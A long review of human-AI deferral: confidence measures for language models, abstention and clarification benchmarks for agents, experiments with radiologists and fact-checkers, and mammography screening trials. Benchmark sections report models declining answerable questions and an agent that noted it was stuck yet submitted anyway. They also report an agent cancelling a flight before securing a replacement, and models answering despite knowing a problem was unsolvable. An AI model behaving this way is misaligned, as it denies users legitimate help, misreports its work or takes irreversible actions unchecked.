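The people whose decisions were recorded didn't know that a system would later "defer" those cases to them. A radiologist who knows that the AI was unsure might look more carefully, or become too quick to suspect cancer. Palomba and colleagues cite an experiment in which telling people that a case had been deferred made them more accurate on cases the AI would have gotten right. It had no clear effect on cases the AI would have gotten wrong, which are the ones where human help matters most.

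Replay is also reliable only if people would decide a case the same way whatever other cases they received. The radiologists whose decisions were archived read both easy and hard mammograms. Under the German rule, the AI would remove clear cancers as well as clearly normal exams, so Leibig and colleagues expect the share of cancers among the rest to stay about the same. But the remaining exams would be harder on average, and a radiologist who reads only those might tire sooner or become more cautious.

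For the same reason, a reduction in reads may overstate the time saved. If a third of the mammograms remain and each takes twice as long as the old average, the number of reads falls by two-thirds but total reading time falls by only a third.

An archive can also go out of date. The UK mammograms date from 2012 to 2015, and scanners and patients have changed since. Researchers can partly test for such changes with records from somewhere new. When Dvijotham and colleagues applied an AI to a US population it had not trained on, the AI became less accurate, but CoDoC still raised specificity from the radiologists' 88.0% to 91.2% at the same sensitivity. They had first retuned CoDoC on local exams with known diagnoses, so the test shows that CoDoC can adapt once someone has noticed the change and collected new data. The German test is stronger in this respect because the thresholds stayed the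 same at the two new sites, although both belonged to the same national programme.

Once a deferral system is running, people no longer judge the cases it keeps, so its records are too incomplete for a full replay. If the AI's answers to deferred cases are also missing, Palomba and colleagues propose comparing cases just on either side of the threshold. With a threshold of 80%, letters at 79% and 81% confidence should be almost equally hard, so any difference in accuracy is mostly due to who decided. The comparison can't show whether the human or the AI is more accurate on letters at 99%. It also needs many cases close to the threshold, and in most of the tests with real human answers, the estimates were too uncertain to show which was better there.

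## Tests of whether language models and agents know when to ask

A large language model writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, assigning a probability to each possible next token rather than to each answer in a fixed list. Multiplying the probabilities of an answer's tokens gives the probability of that exact wording, not the probability that the answer is right. For example, a model asked for the capital of Australia may divide its probability among "Canberra", "It's Canberra" and "The capital is Canberra". Each wording then gets a low probability, even if the model almost always gives the same answer. Long answers also score lower than short ones, because each extra token multiplies the total by a number below 1.

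### Four ways to measure confidence

**Token probabilities** are more useful on a yes-or-no question. A developer can show the model its own answer, ask whether that answer is correct, and compare the probabilities of "yes" and "no" as the next token. If these are 0.6 and 0.2, the confidence is 0.6/(0.6 + 0.2), or 75%. This takes one short extra call, but token probabilities are unavailable for many commercial models. Training on human ratings can also distort them, as ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026) note in *ConfidenceBench*.

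**A stated percentage** is a confidence score the model writes after its answer. It takes a few extra tokens and works with any model, but small models tend to write a high number every time. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports that models with 3 to 9 billion parameters give near-maximum confidence scores more than 90% of the time, whether they are right or wrong. In *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026), the average stated confidence of small models was 60 to 78 percentage points above their accuracy, and some replies contained no readable number.

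Measuring **agreement among repeated answers** requires running the model many times, so ten answers take about ten times as much computation as one. Semantic entropy, which *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (2026) traces to a 2023 paper by Kuhn and colleagues, first groups the answers by meaning. Suppose six of ten answers mean Canberra, three mean Sydney and one means Melbourne. The entropy is −(0.6 log 0.6 + 0.3 log 0.3 + 0.1 log 0.1), or about 0.90. It would be 0 if all ten agreed and 2.30 if all ten differed. A program that compared only the wording might count these as ten different answers. Like a count of matching answers, semantic entropy misses a mistake that the model repeats every time.

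**A trained checker** is a separate model that learns from past answers marked right or wrong. It often also needs access to the language model's internal activations. *Confidently Wrong* (2026) tested such checkers on financial questions, with people reviewing the 20% of answers that looked most doubtful. For two small open models, the checker caught 7.5 and 12 percentage points more of the errors than the yes-or-no method. Both checkers and methods based on the output missed most of the wrong answers that the models gave with high confidence. Checkers caught 26–40% of these, and the output-based methods caught 7–25%.

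Strong, Men and Noble (2024), in *Trustworthy and Practical AI for Healthcare*, compared a checker's confidence with confidence stated as a percentage on reports of spinal scans. The average gap between confidence and accuracy was 27 points for the stated percentages and 1 point for the checker. However, about 95% of the findings were negative, so easy negatives dominated the average. When the researchers gave more weight to the less common confidence levels, the gap was 23 points for the stated percentages and 8 points for the checker.

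The choice of score can greatly change how many cases people have to review. In *Scaling large language model-assisted line-of-therapy adjudication with human-in-the-loop evidence-calibrated selection* (2026), a language model used medical records to determine when patients had moved to a new line of treatment. To bring the remaining errors down to 5%, clinicians had to review 62% of patients when they started with the model's least confident answers and 45% when they used a purpose-built selector. A perfect selector would have required them to review 30%.

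### Calibration and abstention tests

ffrench-Constant and colleagues asked 15 models 200 multiple-choice questions, each with four options, and had them state a percentage with every answer. Some questions were impossible to answer without having been there, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a given day. The study used the Brier score, which is the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, counting a right answer as 1 and a wrong one as 0. A wrong answer at 90% confidence adds 0.81, and a right one adds 0.01. Guessing at random and always stating 25% gives an average of 0.1875.

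The best models, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, both had a Brier score of 0.103 (lower is better). One volunteer with internet access and a minute per question scored 0.105. Five of the 15 models did worse than guessing at random with 25% confidence. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite did worst, scoring 0.367, and almost all of its stated confidences were either close to 25% or between 80% and 100%. The Brier score also improves when a model gets more answers right, so it does not measure calibration alone. Newer models have since overtaken all 15.

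Another kind of test gives models questions that they should decline to answer. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) contains more than 35,000 such questions from 20 datasets. They fall into six groups: questions with no known answer, a false premise, out-of-date information, a subjective answer, missing context or an unclear purpose. One asks how much prednisone to give a dog at 5 mg per kilogram, without stating the dog's weight. Larger models were hardly better at abstaining than smaller ones in the same family. Two models trained to reason step by step abstained 24% less on average than the models they were built from, and often gave a definite answer after expressing doubt in their reasoning. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) likewise found that reasoning models can represent internally that a problem has no solution and still answer it.

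Those results describe models from 2024 and early 2025, such as GPT-4o and o1. Some newer models abstain too much. *Arctic Questions, Missing Answers* (2026) gave eight models multiple-choice questions about Arctic science with an option to abstain. When the right answer was among the options, abstention ranged from 0% for ChatGPT 5.6 Terra to 63% for ChatGPT Astra, with the Claude models at 36–49%. The researchers then replaced the right answer with another wrong one, which should have raised abstention sharply. It rose by only 1.5 to 11.1 points, and the rise was statistically clear for just two models. The differences between models therefore seem to come mostly from how readily each model answers in general.

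*EarthRecord* (2026) tested agents on questions about changes in land over four decades of satellite images. Most declined nearly all the questions that lacked sufficient evidence, but some also declined many that had answers:

| Model | Declined without enough evidence | Declined when asked to recognise something in the images |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 35 of 36 runs | 4.2% |
| GPT-6 Sol | 35 of 36 | 4.6% |
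| GPT-6.1 Sol | 36 of 36 | 29.7% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 36 of 36 | 38.8% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 5 of 36 | 0.0% |

GPT-6 Astra usually gave up after about two steps, mostly without opening an image. It declined 25 recognition questions on all three attempts, and Claude Opus 5.5 answered 12 of these correctly every time. In a deferral system, those 12 would have gone to a person unnecessarily. The test has only 12 unanswerable questions, and each model attempted them three times.

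### Why right-or-wrong grading encourages guessing

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) argues that common tests reward guessing. If a right answer scores one point and a wrong answer or "I don't know" scores zero, a guess with a 10% chance of being right scores 0.1 points on average. Abstaining never scores higher than guessing, so training a model to maximise its score does not encourage it to abstain. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) lists eight widely used tests that are graded this way, covering science, mathematics, programming and other subjects.

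Taking points off for wrong answers changes the best strategy. If a wrong answer loses k points, answering with probability p of being right earns p − k(1 − p) on average. As in Chow's rule, answering is then better than abstaining only when p is above a threshold, here k/(1 + k). With k = 1 the threshold is 50%, and with k = 9 it is 90%.

A grading scheme affects a model only if developers train on it or use it to choose between models. Kirichenko and colleagues found some evidence that training matters when they tested saved versions of one model from successive stages of training. The stage that rewarded verifiably correct answers reduced abstention.

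*Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (2025) ran a more direct test by training the small model Qwen3-8B with a reward that gave one point for either a right answer or an admission of uncertainty, and nothing for a wrong answer. On one set of factual questions, the model went from rarely abstaining to abstaining on 55% of them, and its accuracy on the questions it answered rose from 22% to 40%. After training, it was right on about 18% of all the questions and wrong on 27%, whereas before it had been wrong on most of them. The model could have earned full marks by never answering, so the reward does not explain why it still answered 45% of the questions.

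*Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) varied the size of the reward for abstaining and found that a moderate reward reduced wrong answers without a severe loss of performance, especially in larger models. The experiments support the claim that rewards affect guessing, but they do not show how much of commercial models' guessing is due to rewards.

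### From a cheap model to a stronger one to a person

A system can try a stronger model before it asks a person. In *Towards a Cascaded LLM Framework for Cost-effective Human-AI Decision-Making*, Fanconi and van der Schaar (2025) had an 8-billion-parameter model check a 1-billion-parameter model's answers and rewrite those that seemed wrong. On easy science questions, accuracy rose more than twice as much per unit of extra computing as it did when the larger model answered everything. On two sets of medical exam questions, the method brought no clear gain because none of the confidence scores worked well.

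Tian, Chen and Queiroz (2026), in *HIRA*, describe a full pipeline that sorts trade-finance documents, such as invoices and certificates, into 80 categories. It works in three stages:

1. A search compares the new document with labelled ones by wording, meaning and appearance. If one category receives at least 67.5% of the total match score, the system accepts it.
2. Otherwise, a language model reads the document's text, the five closest matches and descriptions of the categories. The system accepts its answer if the stated confidence is high enough and the category appears among the five matches.
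3. A person labels the remaining documents. Each label joins the search index and helps with later documents.

At first, the language model output its confidence as a number. Small models tended to repeat 0.950, the threshold in their instructions, so the developers had the model choose from five confidence levels instead.

As the system worked through 30,233 documents, the share it sent to a person fell from about 18.8% to 6.2%. People labelled 1,945 documents in all, which took one reviewer roughly six working days. By the end, the search settled 62% of documents without the language model. The thresholds stayed the same throughout, and as the escalation rate fell, the automated stages' accuracy on a separate test set rose from 88.0% to 92.7%.

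The error rate among the documents the system kept is less certain, because the 7.3% error rate on the test set includes documents that would have gone to a person. If the escalation rate there was also 6.2%, the error rate among the kept documents could be anywhere from about 1%, if the system was wrong on every escalated document, to about 8%, if it was right on all of them.

Early human labelling also improved the later system. On a public set of scanned documents, raising the language model's threshold from 0.90 to 0.95 increased the share that people labelled from 13% to 25%. The final score, which combines missed and false labels and is averaged across categories, rose from 0.907 to 0.942.

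A stronger model may not help with the hardest cases. In *The Differential Reasoning Router*, Lyu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested a system at the online retailer Wayfair that checks product photographs against 11 rules. The system sends each photograph to a model that uses step-by-step reasoning, to the same model without it, or to a person. On the 21.7% of photographs that went to people, the model was right 34% of the time with reasoning and 40% without it.

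The whole system was 82.8% accurate if every human answer is counted as right, and it used 66% fewer reasoning tokens than running the reasoning version every time. It was wrong on about 22% of the photographs it decided itself. A simpler rule based on the models' stated confidence reached 82.0% accuracy while sending 20.0% of the photographs to people, so the more elaborate router mainly reduced computation.

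Human review usually costs far more than running the models. *Evaluating Decision Models for Text Annotation in Computational Social Science* (2026) estimates that labelling 1,000 texts fully automatically costs $0.027. Sending the texts labelled with less than 90% confidence to people raises the cost to between $31 and $625, depending on whether a human label costs 5 cents or $1. These figures imply that people review about 62% of the texts.

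Strong and colleagues' system for medical reports defers directly to a person, without consulting a stronger model first, and gives that person its reasons for and against a diagnosis. In a pilot, 20 biomedical researchers judged the 30 findings on which the model was least certain. They saw its reasoning only when they disagreed with it, and could then change their answer. All 20 became more accurate. However, none specialised in spinal disorders, and the test did not separate the effect of reading the reasons from the effect of learning that the model disagreed.

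### Agents that can ask

An agent carries out a task in many steps, such as searching files, running code or booking a flight, and could stop to ask at any of them. If it gets each of 20 steps right 98% of the time and any mistake ruins the task, it completes 67% of its tasks. If it has a 5% chance of asking a needless question at each of those steps, it asks an average of one per task.

An agent may need to ask a person for information or permission. If someone asks it to book a restaurant table but doesn't say how many guests, it needs information. If someone asks it to delete old backups, it may know exactly which files they mean and still need permission, because deletion is irreversible. A better model can work out more of the missing information itself, but that does not give it authority to act. Asking for permission also leaves more to the person, who can stop the action rather than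 just supply a fact.

KnowNo, a method that Allen Ren and colleagues published in 2023, uses conformal prediction to decide when a robot should ask for information. Suppose someone tells a robot to put the bowl in the microwave, but there are two bowls, one metal and one plastic. A language model lists possible actions and gives each a probability. The developer has already tested the system on tasks with known right answers and found, say, that the right action had a probability of at least 0.25 in 85% of them. The robot keeps every action with a probability of at least 0.25. If only one remains, it acts, and if several remain, it asks the person to choose.

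If new tasks resemble the test tasks, the kept actions include the right one at least 85% of the time, with a small correction for the number of test tasks. For tasks with several steps, KnowNo sets the threshold using the right action's lowest probability at any step, so the 85% minimum applies to the whole task.

Software agents often lack information they need, and no list of options shows them at the start what is missing. *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues, 2026) modified 300 programming and database tasks so that three to five necessary details in each were missing, ambiguous or contradictory. The agent could ask a simulated person, who answered only questions about those details. Each agent had three attempts at a task and passed if any one succeeded.

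| Model | Solved with full information | Solved when it had to ask | Gaps it missed | Needless questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Databases** | | | | |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 86.0% | 5.3% | 86.0% | 44.7% |
| GPT-5.4 | 86.0% | 17.3% | 77.3% | 45.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.7% | 35.3% | 40.8% | 64.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.7% | 39.3% | 38.8% | 45.7% |
| **Programming** | | | | |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 67.3% | 2.0% | 76.5% | 43.5% |
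| GPT-5.4 | 67.3% | 1.3% | 73.0% | 47.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 84.7% | 5.3% | 63.8% | 52.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 69.1% | 9.4% | 65.4% | 73.7% |

Compounding explains much of the drop. An agent that finds each gap 61% of the time, as Claude Opus 4.6 did on database tasks, would find all four gaps in a typical task on 14% of attempts. With three independent attempts, it would succeed at least once on 36% of tasks, close to the actual 39%.

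The GPT models seldom noticed that anything was missing, while Claude sometimes wrote in its reasoning that it was stuck but submitted its work anyway. The models had to explore to find the gaps. When Claude could read the database tasks but not look at the databases, it found only 11% of the gaps, down from 61%.

Every task in HiL-Bench requires the agent to ask a question, so the test cannot show whether an agent would proceed without asking when it has all the information it needs. *AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses 263 pairs of tasks that differ in a single detail. The agent should act in one version and refuse or ask for clarification in the other. It must get both right, so an agent that always acts or always refuses scores zero. The best of 17 models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, got 59.5% of the pairs right, and 13 scored below 50%. Some agents stopped too late. For example,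 an agent might cancel a flight, find that it could not book the replacement, and only then report the problem.

*iPrefBench* (2026) tests agents that operate phones. The best one asked for just 44.3% of the details that only the user knew. Adding a separate step for questions raised that share and the success rate, but led to more needless questions.

*PersonaCUABench* (2026) tested computer-using agents with simulated users who left out some requirements, mostly when asking for information. On those tasks, GPT-6 Astra asked a question in 23.0% of runs and Claude Opus 5.5 in 11.8%, while every other model asked in 5% or fewer. Of the 609 questions the models asked in total, only 24% were about something the user had left out. Another 53% were about requirements the user had already stated, and the rest weren't about any requirement.

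The agents were better at asking for permission when told to. On tasks that involved taking an action, they asked for permission in 78% of runs where the user wanted to review the action first and in 16% of runs where the user had told them to go ahead. However, the simulated users contradicted the task in 9% of their answers, and agents that received such answers scored about half as well as the others.

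Training can improve a model's choice of when to ask. Trinh and colleagues trained a 32-billion-parameter model with a reward of 0.3 points for each relevant question, a penalty of 0.1 for each irrelevant or repeated one, and a bonus for the share of gaps it found. The trained model missed fewer gaps and solved more tasks, and a smaller share of its questions were needless. Training on database tasks also helped with programming, and vice versa. Without the bonus, this scoring makes a question worth asking if it has more than a 25% chance of being relevant. If people's time were scarcer, a developer could raise the penalty to 0.9, which would raise the threshold to 75%.

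## Experiments with people and screening trials

Unlike replays such as CoDoC's, experiments with people can show whether they judge a case differently once they know that the AI deferred it, see the AI's best guess or stop receiving the easy cases.

### How people judge a deferred case

In *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction*, Bondi, Koster and colleagues (2021) varied what people knew about the AI's decision. Participants judged whether photographs from motion-triggered cameras in the Serengeti contained an animal. About seven in ten such photographs are empty because heat or wind set off the camera, and a distant or camouflaged animal is easy to miss. An AI scored each photograph, and a rule deferred those with scores in a middle range, about 1% of the total.

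The researchers recruited 198 people online and showed each of them 80 photographs, all of which the AI had deferred. Each person saw 20 photographs with each of four messages:

| Message | Human accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 58.4% |
| The AI deferred | 61.9% |
| The AI's prediction | About 56.5% |
| Both | About 59% |

(The last two figures follow from averages that the paper gives for pairs of messages.)

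Telling people only that the AI had deferred raised their accuracy by 3.5 percentage points. Bondi and colleagues suspect that people expected a hard photograph and concentrated more, but they did not measure how long people took to answer. In a real work queue, people would see this message on every case, so the effect might wear off.

Showing people the AI's prediction made them less accurate overall. Their accuracy rose by 5.1 points on photographs the AI had got right and fell by 8.7 points on those it had got wrong. Before seeing the predictions, people already agreed with about 70% of the AI's right answers but only 45% of its wrong ones, so wrong predictions could change a larger share of their answers than right ones could. People also followed the AI more when they were unsure of their own answer.

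The overall harm from showing the AI's prediction depends on how often the AI is right. The researchers chose the 80 photographs so that it was right on exactly half. It was right on 58% of all the deferred photographs, and at that rate the net loss from showing the prediction would be less than one point. If the two effects stayed the same size, showing the prediction would help overall if the AI were right on more than 63% of the deferred photographs.

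The choice of photographs also exaggerates people's advantage over the AI. They scored 61.9% and the AI 50%, but weighting the results to the real mix gives people about 60% and the AI 58%. Deferring to these participants would have gained very little. Two experts who worked with the Serengeti photographs also did better when they knew that the AI had deferred, though Bondi and colleagues do not expect the same pattern in every task.

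In *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, Jabbour, Fouhey and Banovic (2025) compared clinicians' decisions without AI, with an AI that always showed its prediction, and with one that hid predictions likely to be wrong. Hiding these predictions restored some of the accuracy that clinicians lose when shown a wrong one. But clinicians who saw a message that the AI had abstained missed more conditions and undertreated patients, especially if they had never used AI in their practice. They may have taken this to mean that the AI had found nothing. If so, the message may need to include an explicit warning that a condition could be present.

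Hemmer, Westphal and colleagues (2023), in *Human-AI Collaboration*, found that people performed better and were more satisfied with the task when an AI delegated cases to them. They attribute both effects to greater self-efficacy, a person's belief that they can do the task. It seems plausible that delegation may build this confidence when the cases suit the person, but could lower it when they are just the cases hardest for the AI.

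### When people choose what to delegate

Instead of using a rejector, a system can let the person decide which cases the AI should take. Fügener, Grahl and colleagues compared the two arrangements in *Cognitive Challenges in Human–Artificial Intelligence Collaboration*, using image classification experiments in which the AI was more accurate than the people.

When the AI passed the images it was uncertain about to people, the pair did better than the AI alone. When people chose which images to pass to the AI, they did better than without it, but not better than the AI alone. In theory, good delegation by people could have beaten every other arrangement, but people misjudged which images were hard for them. For example, someone who is sure that a malamute is a husky will keep the image and get it wrong.

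The working paper *Cognitive challenges in human-AI collaboration* reports that people tried diligently to follow a delegation strategy the researchers gave them, so distrust of machines does not explain the result. The AI, by contrast, gained even from delegating to people who were poor at the task.

*Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (2026) found a similar gap between confidence and results. Participants who felt more comfortable delegating to AI before the session were more confident in their output afterward (a correlation of 0.68), but their output was no more complete or valid. Judging from the significance levels, the study had only about 20 participants, so it could have missed a modest difference in quality.

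### Showing radiologists the AI's answer

Many hospitals use AI to assist radiologists, who still make every decision. *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) tested whether this works better than dividing the cases between AI and radiologists. In the study, which first appeared as a working paper in 2023, 227 professional radiologists read chest X-rays from 324 past patients.

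The radiologists saw either the X-ray alone or the X-ray with the AI's predictions, the patient's clinical history, or both. The AI, an academic model called CheXpert, used only the X-ray. For each possible medical condition, radiologists gave a probability that it was present and said whether they would recommend treatment or follow-up. Some of them read the same patients' X-rays in all four setups, with at least two weeks between readings so that they would forget the earlier ones.

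Most chest conditions have no definitive test, so the researchers used the average opinion of five experienced chest specialists as the correct answer. "Accuracy" here means agreement with that panel. CheXpert alone was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. Combining each radiologist's judgement with the AI's prediction in the best possible way would have been more accurate than 86% of them.

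Seeing the AI's predictions moved the radiologists' estimates 18% closer to the AI's but did not significantly improve their average accuracy, and it made them about 4% slower. Seeing the clinical history reduced their average error by 4%, so they had useful information that the AI lacked.

The AI's predictions helped radiologists when it was confident that a condition was absent and did harm when it was uncertain, a difference that the average does not show. Extra information would never make someone who used it correctly do worse on average, so the researchers looked for mistakes in how radiologists combined the evidence.

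In the experiment, radiologists made two errors in using the AI's predictions. They gave the AI's evidence only about a quarter of the weight it should have had. This error alone would do no harm, because a radiologist who adjusts their assessment too little still adjusts it in the right direction. But they also treated the AI's prediction as independent of their own reading, even though both came from the same X-ray.

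Suppose 20% of patients have a condition. A radiologist sees a faint shadow on one patient's scan and estimates a 30% chance that the patient has it. The AI bases its estimate on the same shadow and gives 40%. If the AI's figure adds no new information, the radiologist's estimate should stay at 30%. But a radiologist who treats the figure as separate evidence would count the shadow twice. The AI's estimate raises the odds from the usual 1:4 to 2:3, a factor of 2.67, and multiplying the radiologist's own odds of 3:7 by that factor gives 8:7, or 53%, which is higher than either estimate. With the weights that Agarwal and colleagues estimated, the result would be 38%, a smaller error in the same direction.

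Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026) develop a theory of this mistake in *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration*. In their model, whether AI advice helps or harms depends on how capable the AI is and how much its knowledge overlaps with the person's.

Agarwal and colleagues then calculated whether each X-ray, given the AI's prediction, would be best read by the AI alone, a radiologist alone, or a radiologist who sees the prediction. They put the cost of a radiologist's time at $10 per patient and estimated from the radiologists' decisions that a false alarm is half as bad as a missed diagnosis.

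For airspace opacity, a cloudy area in the lung, the AI should decide almost every case if a missed diagnosis costs less than $100. As that cost rises, radiologists should take more cases, up to 51%, and decide most of those without seeing the AI's prediction. Compared with having a radiologist read everything, the most accurate division results in fewer costly errors and saves $4.90 per patient.

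The reason is that showing radiologists the AI's prediction was rarely the best choice at any level of AI confidence. When the AI was confident that a condition was absent, it did better alone than a radiologist who had seen its prediction. When it was uncertain, radiologists usually did better without seeing the prediction.

This result was calculated from readings of a mixed set of X-rays, and no radiologist worked under the proposed division. Agarwal and colleagues acknowledge that radiologists might behave differently if they knew they were receiving only the cases the AI was uncertain about. The calculation also covers one condition at a time, while a patient may have several.

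Training could change the conclusion, because many more cases would be best decided by a radiologist with AI assistance if radiologists combined the evidence correctly. About 48% of the radiologists improved with AI assistance. Agarwal and colleagues cite two follow-up analyses of who benefits. Yu and colleagues (2024) found that neither experience nor accuracy without AI reliably predicts the gain, while Martin (2026) found larger gains among radiologists who were better at judging their own accuracy.

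Some doctors support the proposal to divide the work. Applied Radiology's *Reimagining AI in Radiology* (2025) describes an editorial in which Pranav Rajpurkar and Eric Topol call for clearly separate roles for radiologists and AI. Rajpurkar is also an author of the radiology experiment, so the editorial is not independent support for that experiment's findings.

### Testing a division of work on new people

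*Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025) directly tested a division of work between people and AI. Participants judged whether statements drawn from Wikipedia were true or false. They could search the web and were paid more for accurate answers. OpenAI's GPT-4o, without internet access, gave each statement a probability of being true.

In the first stage, 1,501 people each judged 30 statements after seeing the AI's probability. The researchers used these answers to find the range in which people did better than the AI. People should decide statements that the AI gave a 33% to 69% chance of being true, and the AI should decide the rest. In the second stage, 2,000 new participants tested this rule and four others:

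| Who decides | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Person without AI | 68.9% |
| Person who sees the AI's probability | 72.3% |
| Person who sees one of three broad levels of probability | 72.5% |
| AI alone | 73.3% |
| AI when confident, otherwise a person without AI | 74.7% |
| AI when confident, otherwise a person who sees the AI's probability | 74.9% |

Dividing the statements between the AI and people was better than leaving them all to either one. The gain over the AI alone was 1.6 points. This is stronger evidence than a replay gives, because people actually judged the deferred statements under the rule. Showing people the AI's probability on those statements added only 0.2 points, which could be due to chance.

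When people had to make every decision, seeing the AI's probability still raised their accuracy by 3.5 points, and three broad levels worked as well as an exact figure. An organisation that must have a person decide every case therefore has good reason to show that person the AI's answer, at least for this task.

The fact-checkers, like the radiologists, gave the AI too little influence, but for a different reason. They gave its probabilities about the right weight but relied too much on their own judgement. For example, 29% of the statements they called definitely false were true. Agarwal and colleagues estimate that correcting this overconfidence would raise accuracy by 1.7 points, while correcting the weight on the AI's evidence would raise it by 0.1 points. They suggest that professionals may know their own abilities but distrust outside advice, while amateurs may trust outside advice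 but misjudge their own abilities.

The researchers also estimated what would happen with GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading model in mid-2026. With web access, it was right on 86.4% of the statements. The share of statements that people should decide fell from 45.5% with GPT-4o to 13.9%, and the gain from involving people fell from 2.3 points to 0.4. Most of the statements left to them were near the edge of the range, where people were barely better than the AI.

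No participants worked with Sol, so these estimates assume that people would respond to its probabilities as they did to GPT-4o's. The answer key also limits the comparison, since the researchers checked 20 of Sol's apparent mistakes and traced 12 to wrong or ambiguous labels.

In this example the escalation rate fell because the AI improved, but the same analysis shows that the rate can also fall when the AI does worse. GPT-4o was right on 73.3% of statements when the researchers used its token probabilities and on 67.5% when they had it state a percentage. The share of statements that the best rule sent to people also fell, from 45.5% to 33.2%, because fewer of the stated percentages were in the range where people do better than the AI.

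### Screening trials in Sweden and Germany

Trials in live screening can show effects on patients that experiments with old scans cannot. The largest randomised test is MASAI (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence), in Sweden. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) report its final results in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity*, published in *The Lancet*.

The trial randomly assigned 105,934 women to two groups of equal size and excluded 19 from the analysis. In the control group, two radiologists read every mammogram. In the other group, a commercial AI first gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10, according to AusDoc's *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows*. One radiologist read those scoring 1 to 9, and two read those scoring 10. The AI also marked suspicious areas for the radiologists, according to Lund University.

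The main outcome was the rate of interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between a clear screening result and the next screening round, or within two years of a woman's last screening. Screening missed some of these cancers, and others grew afterward.

| Outcome | With AI | Two radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Cancers found at screening per 1,000 women | About 6.4 | About 5.0 |
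| Sensitivity | About 80% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Reading workload | 44% lower | |

The interval-cancer rates are from HealthDay (2026), and the specificities and the control group's sensitivity are from Epocrates. ICT&health's *AI-supported mammography leads to fewer aggressive breast cancers* (2026) reports the fall in workload and a 29% rise in detection, both from earlier analyses of the trial. The approximate figures are calculated from these numbers, with sensitivity defined as the share of all screen-detected and interval cancers that screening found.

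The trial shows that the AI-supported process did not meaningfully increase the rate of interval cancers. It is weaker evidence for the 12% reduction in AusDoc's headline. The rates amount to about 82 interval cancers in the AI-supported group and 93 in the other, and a difference of 11 would often occur by chance.

With AI, screening found about 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women, but interval cancers fell by only about 0.2 per 1,000, so most of the extra cancers would probably not have been diagnosed before the next screening without AI. Finding them early may have spared some women a more advanced cancer later, but others may have had slow-growing cancers that would never have harmed them. AusDoc also reports 21% fewer large tumours and 27% fewer of certain more aggressive types among the interval cancers. This suggests a real benefit, but these figures are based on even smaller numbers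 of women.

MASAI cannot separate the effects of choosing one or two readers and marking suspicious areas. Choosing the number of readers explains most of the reduction in readings. A 44% reduction from two readings per woman leaves 1.12, so about one woman in eight had a second reader. The marks may explain much of the extra detection, because removing a reader should not by itself lead to more cancers being found.

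Germany's PRAIM study was larger but not randomised. It compared double reading with and without AI among women aged 50 to 69. The data released with *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) cover 461,818 screening cases at 12 sites. Vara, the company behind the German replay described earlier, supplied the AI and took part in the study.

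If a radiologist judged a mammogram normal but the AI had flagged it as suspicious, the system's safety net highlighted the area and prompted the radiologist to look again. Healthcare in Europe's *Mammography screening enhanced by AI* reports that cancer detection was nearly 18% higher with AI. According to European Medical Journal's *AI Boosts Breast Cancer Detection in Real-World Study*, doctors using AI found cancer in 17.9% of the women they recalled for more tests, compared with 14.9% without AI, and in 64.5% of biopsies, compared with 59.2%. The detection and recall figures together imply that the extra detection did not require recalling more women.

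However, the radiologists chose whether to use the AI. Suppose those who chose to use it would find seven cancers per 1,000 women with or without it, and the others would find six. Detection would then appear 17% higher with AI even though the AI had no effect. The same problem arises if radiologists tended to turn the AI on for particular kinds of mammogram. Researchers can adjust for differences they have recorded, such as a woman's age, but not for those they haven't. In MASAI, random assignment made the two groups similar in both recorded and unrecorded characteristics.

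PRAIM also had no results on interval cancers when it was published. CancerNetwork's *AI-Supported Mammography Screening Leads to Increased Breast Cancer Detection Rate* quotes the researchers as leaving both these and the stage of cancers found in later screening rounds to follow-up studies. PRAIM's main contribution is showing that radiologists at many sites could use the system in ordinary work without an apparent loss of accuracy.

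### Releasing results without a human reader

In both studies, at least one radiologist read each mammogram, so the AI's coverage was zero, although using AI in MASAI nearly halved the reading work. The trials support using AI to decide how much human attention a scan gets, but they do not test what happens when nobody checks a scan that the AI calls normal.

The radiology experiment is more directly relevant to automatic reporting of chest X-rays. When CheXpert put the chance of a condition below 20%, its prediction alone was closer to the panel's answer than the radiologists' answers were, whether or not they had seen the prediction. This supports letting an AI rule out a condition when it is confident, but the main analysis covered only two broad findings. To report an X-ray as normal, an AI has to rule out everything a radiologist would look for. If it wrongly ruled out each of 14 conditions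 in 0.1% of patients, up to 1.4% of its normal reports would miss something.

Those patients are also harder to follow up than women in breast screening, who return for another mammogram after a set time. Interval cancers, which are diagnosed between screenings, also reveal some of the errors. Patients who have had a chest X-ray may have no next appointment. Agarwal and colleagues point out that doctors order further tests partly based on the radiologist's report, so a patient the AI wrongly clears is less likely to have the test that would reveal the mistake.

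A live study would need radiologists to reread a random sample of the X-rays the AI had cleared and to check later hospital records. If the AI had missed something important in 0.5% of the cleared X-rays, rereading 2,000 would find about ten such errors, give or take three. To compare the AI with a radiologist, the study would also need to have X-rays the radiologist had called normal reread, because radiologists miss things too.

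### What is left in the queue

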